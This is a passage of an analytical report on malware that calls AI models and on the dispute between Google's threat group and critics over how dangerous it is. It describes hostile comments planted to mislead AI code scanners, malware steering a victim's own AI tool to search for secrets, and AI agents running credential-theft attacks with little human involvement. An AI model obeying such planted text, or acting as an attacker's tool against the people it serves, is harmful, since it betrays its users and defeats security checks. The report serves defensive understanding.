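SentinelLABS adds that developers should be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. For scripts, they could strip out the comments first, which would remove the text in FruitShell, Hades and GuardBreaker without changing what the code does. This would not work on macOS.Gaslight, where the fake messages are part of the compiled program's data, so the analysis tool has to either pass the text to the model as hostile data or withhold it.

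## The dispute over how dangerous this malware was

GTIG listed both families as part of "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Critics replied the same day that the malware was poor and the alarm was exaggerated. QuietVault's AI step found few of the secrets that the Nx attack leaked, and nobody has shown that FruitShell's comment misled a scanner.

### Google's case

GTIG was arguing mainly about where malware was heading. It called the new techniques an early indicator, admitted they were still nascent, and expected to see more of them. On this view, a crude or unfinished program still matters because it shows what attackers are trying to build. PromptSteal was the best evidence, since APT28 had used it on real targets and somebody was still improving it. Newer samples disguised their code and changed how they contacted the attackers' server.

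Five families from one year can't establish a trend, and Google claimed more than they support. Even Joyce, whose wording was milder, wrote that attackers were moving from experimentation to wider use. Axios took the discovery as a sign that hackers were getting closer to using AI to "supercharge" their attacks.

GTIG wrote in its report that it had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" in influence operations. The line is easy to misread as a concession about the malware.

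### The critics

In the best-known reply, Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025), Dan Goodin wrote that all five families were easy to detect and had no operational impact. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, saw no credible threat in the malware and thought it showed how slowly attackers were progressing.

Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher at the security company Expel, criticized PromptFlux in particular because it prompted Gemini for ways to evade antivirus software, knowledge that Gemini did not have. Wiz similarly argued that the attackers behind QuietVault would have done better to write the search code in advance.

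The Ars headline is wrong on two points. "AI-developed" suggests that AI wrote the five families, which is not why GTIG listed them. Their faults are therefore evidence about whether a model is useful during an attack, not about how well AI writes malware. The headline also says that the five "fail to work", but attackers used three of them in real operations.

The QuietVault attack exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, and one company lost control of its Amazon cloud, so Goodin's phrase "no operational impact" is wrong if it means that nobody was harmed. Goodin has a much better case if it means that defenders needed no new kind of defence, because blocking installation scripts and limiting what tokens can do would have helped more than anything aimed at AI. The AI step added at most about a tenth of the useful secrets. Neither Goodin's phrase nor GTIG's label "observed in operations"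 separates the damage QuietVault did from the small contribution of its AI feature.

Malware gets easier to detect once a sample is public, because antivirus companies then add signatures for it. A scan in November is therefore weak evidence of whether antivirus software could detect QuietVault in August. QuietVault attacked its victims within hours of the poisoned packages appearing. To show that it was easy to catch, Goodin would need results from the security software on victims' machines on the evening of the attack.

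The figures for newly collected files are more worrying. Arctic Wolf, a security company, examined 22,331 files in a study of AI and malware and found that signature-based antivirus software missed 39% of them when they were collected. Some of those files may have been harmless, like most of the programs SentinelLABS found in its search for AI keys. Security products that monitor how programs behave might also have caught many of the harmful ones.

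Hutchins's objection holds for the version of PromptFlux that GTIG found. GTIG pointed out that PromptFlux always requested the latest release of its model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. This would save the attacker from updating the model by hand, but it would not have given PromptFlux a stronger generation of Gemini. Part of the objection depends on what Gemini could do in 2025, and that part will become outdated. The vague request is a more lasting problem, because the attacker had no way to tell whether the answer would work.

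### Why use a model at all?

Wiz is right that ordinary code would have been more reliable. QuietVault usually had one chance on each machine, and it depended on AI tools whose settings, versions and logins differed from victim to victim. Attackers could still have had reasons to use a model.

A model's answers vary, so the malicious commands can differ between victims, and a signature for one copy may not detect the next. HonestCue, a family that GTIG described in February 2026, uses this idea more sensibly than PromptFlux does. It prompts Gemini for a short program that downloads and runs another piece of malware, then compiles the answer in memory, leaving no copy of the payload on disk. The request looks like ordinary programming, so Gemini is unlikely to refuse it, and Gemini can easily write such code. That avoids the problem Hutchins identified. GTIG thought that one person or a small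 group with modest skills was probably still testing HonestCue.

QuietVault had a different advantage because it used the developer's own AI tool. Such a tool reads files and runs commands all day, so monitoring software may not flag a search it runs for an attacker. QuietVault also had no API key of its own for a provider to cancel, but its approach had a high failure rate.

Some attackers may have used AI just to try something new or to look advanced. Adding the AI request to QuietVault took little work, and it didn't matter much if the request failed, because ordinary code had already taken the tokens. According to SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), Unit 42 found a clearer example of AI for show in a data-stealing program whose connection to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did not work. Unit 42 called this "AI theater". Another sample in the same study used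 a model to judge whether a computer was safe to infect before installing its payload, which is a more plausible use of AI because fixed rules can be too rigid for that decision.

PromptSpy is the best example so far of malware that benefits from using a model. ESET first found this Android backdoor, and GTIG analysed it further in May 2026. PromptSpy sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. Screen layouts differ between phones, so a list of taps written in advance would often miss. The operators can also replace the Gemini key remotely, which makes it less effective for Google to cancel one. GTIG gave no number of victims and found no apps containing PromptSpy on Google Play.

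### Google's view hardens during 2026

The February 2026 edition of the *AI Threat Tracker* was milder than its predecessor, and most of it was compatible with Goodin's view. GTIG had seen no experimental technique that led to "revolutionary paradigm shifts", and no evidence of real criminal attacks using autonomous AI agents, systems in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps by itself.

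In May, GTIG described a move from "nascent" operations to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Most of its evidence had little to do with malware like the five families in the November report. Some of it was about attackers automatically registering large numbers of accounts for access to models and pooling them to avoid bans and bills.

GTIG had also caught criminals preparing a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the script that exploited it. The script had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. The flaw let an attacker get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but only with a valid username and password. GTIG warned the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began.

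The same edition described LongStream, a downloader padded with harmless AI-written code that checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Attackers linked to Russia used it against Ukrainian organisations. They had the model write the filler beforehand, and Wiz thought QuietVault's attackers should also have used the model beforehand.

GTIG's 8 September edition strengthened the case for a real change. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers used AI agents to compromise a cloud resource, then plan, build and run a mass credential theft, all in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, the agents worked from written playbooks, fixed errors and changed IP addresses without constant human help. They obtained thousands of credentials, far more than QuietVault's AI step had found. The targets and methods differ too much for a fair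 comparison, but attackers who run their own agents don't depend on each victim having a suitable one.

GTIG then published its 16 November edition, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers had used a system called exploit_agent. It worked quickly and left plenty of traces for investigators.

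Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" in a statement quoted in *Google*, Mancini's (2026) story for The Hill. The statement describes AI systems that study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack on it without human involvement. Yet GTIG set the overall threat at "Stage 5". Mancini describes this as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, so "autonomous" covers more than one degree of human control.

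### How much AI malware reached real computers

Unit 42 offered the most direct test of the threat in August 2026. It searched records from its customers' computers for 405 samples of AI-related malware. It found 12 and reported that Palo Alto Networks' products had blocked them all. Most of the others were demonstrations, files that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it.

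This supports the critics, but only for the period and kinds of malware the review covered. Its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, two months before the Nx attack, so it can't show how well anything detected QuietVault.

Most of the 12 samples were builds of FunkSec. Another was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. Its valid signature at first made it look legitimate to scanners that check a file without running it. The remaining three had AI-assisted delivery or AI-themed bait. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running, or as using an AI tool on the victim's machine.

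Unit 42's search was also limited because it looked for exact files by their hashes. A program that rewrites itself gets a new hash each time, so this kind of search would have missed most copies of PromptFlux if the malware had ever worked as its author intended.

Unit 42 concluded that AI "does not evade detection". It has good evidence for this conclusion in the case of malware that AI helped to write or advertise, but very little in the case of malware that calls a model. Malware that calls a model may no longer be rare in collections, since about 8% of Arctic Wolf's files, or roughly 1,800, contained signs of it. That figure doesn't measure how many of those files reached a victim.

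### Did anyone copy QuietVault?

Neither the February nor the May edition of the *AI Threat Tracker* describes another family that runs a victim's AI tools to search for secrets. Mandiant used QuietVault as an example of intruders relying on AI tools inside a victim's systems when it reviewed the attacks of 2025. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed case of malware that instead brings its own model and runs it on the victim's computer.

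The attacks most similar to QuietVault use malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with wide access to its user's computer. GTIG reported in May that attackers were distributing add-ons with hidden routines for running commands. Like QuietVault, these add-ons take advantage of the permissions that people give their AI tools, but the user has to install them.

Attackers have shown more interest in what AI tools contain. QuietVault prompted the tools to search, while the Shai-Hulud worm of August 2026 searches the tools' own settings. The worm checks a fixed list of locations, the method Wiz had recommended, and a long list is not hard to maintain.

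AI accounts are themselves worth stealing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that GTIG found underground prices for AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. In one intrusion, an attacker used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud, at the victim's expense.

The conventional method still works well for TeamPCP, a criminal group that GTIG tracks as UNC6780. In March 2026 the group claimed to have compromised several popular programming projects, including LiteLLM, which connects software to different AI models. Its credential stealer took cloud keys and GitHub tokens from automated build systems, and the group profited from them by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it* reports that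 the group also put weapons-related text in its malware to deter AI scanners.

GTIG warned that an attacker with this sort of access could use a company's own AI systems to find and steal sensitive data. This would extend QuietVault's method to a whole organisation, but GTIG had not seen it happen.

### What still divides the two sides

Stronger models changed Google's view more than they changed the critics'. Hutchins and a colleague argued in April 2026 that AI-generated malware was real but detectable, that attackers with little skill got poor results from it, and that the most widely spread claims did not hold up, according to a summary in *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026). Andy Piazza, director of threat intelligence at Unit 42, said later in the year that AI-assisted attacks did not yet justify redesigning an organisation's defences, though early signs were appearing. Hutchins's comments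 came months before GTIG's autumn reports, so they do not address the newer evidence.

There is little dispute left about technique. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told ITPro that one could now assume all attackers use AI and benefit from it, but he also said in November that the new attacks did not depend on "groundbreaking methods". They exploited known, unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale. Recorded Future also sees AI as a multiplier of existing methods.

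The disagreement is over whether speed alone calls for new defences. Hultquist thinks it does, and expects companies to need their own AI agents because people can't keep up. If an agent can turn a software update into an attack within hours, a company that installs updates once a month is vulnerable even though the method is old. Piazza's position is easier to defend for QuietVault, where the known remedies were good enough but people applied them too late.

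Google, Wiz and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, but their commercial interests differ. Google promoted its AI Threat Defense service alongside its warning about autonomous attacks. The service combines Gemini with technology from Wiz and Mandiant. Palo Alto Networks has a reason to report that the products its customers already own are sufficient. Outsiders can't check either company's private data, but the evidence on QuietVault is easier to check because the stolen data was public.
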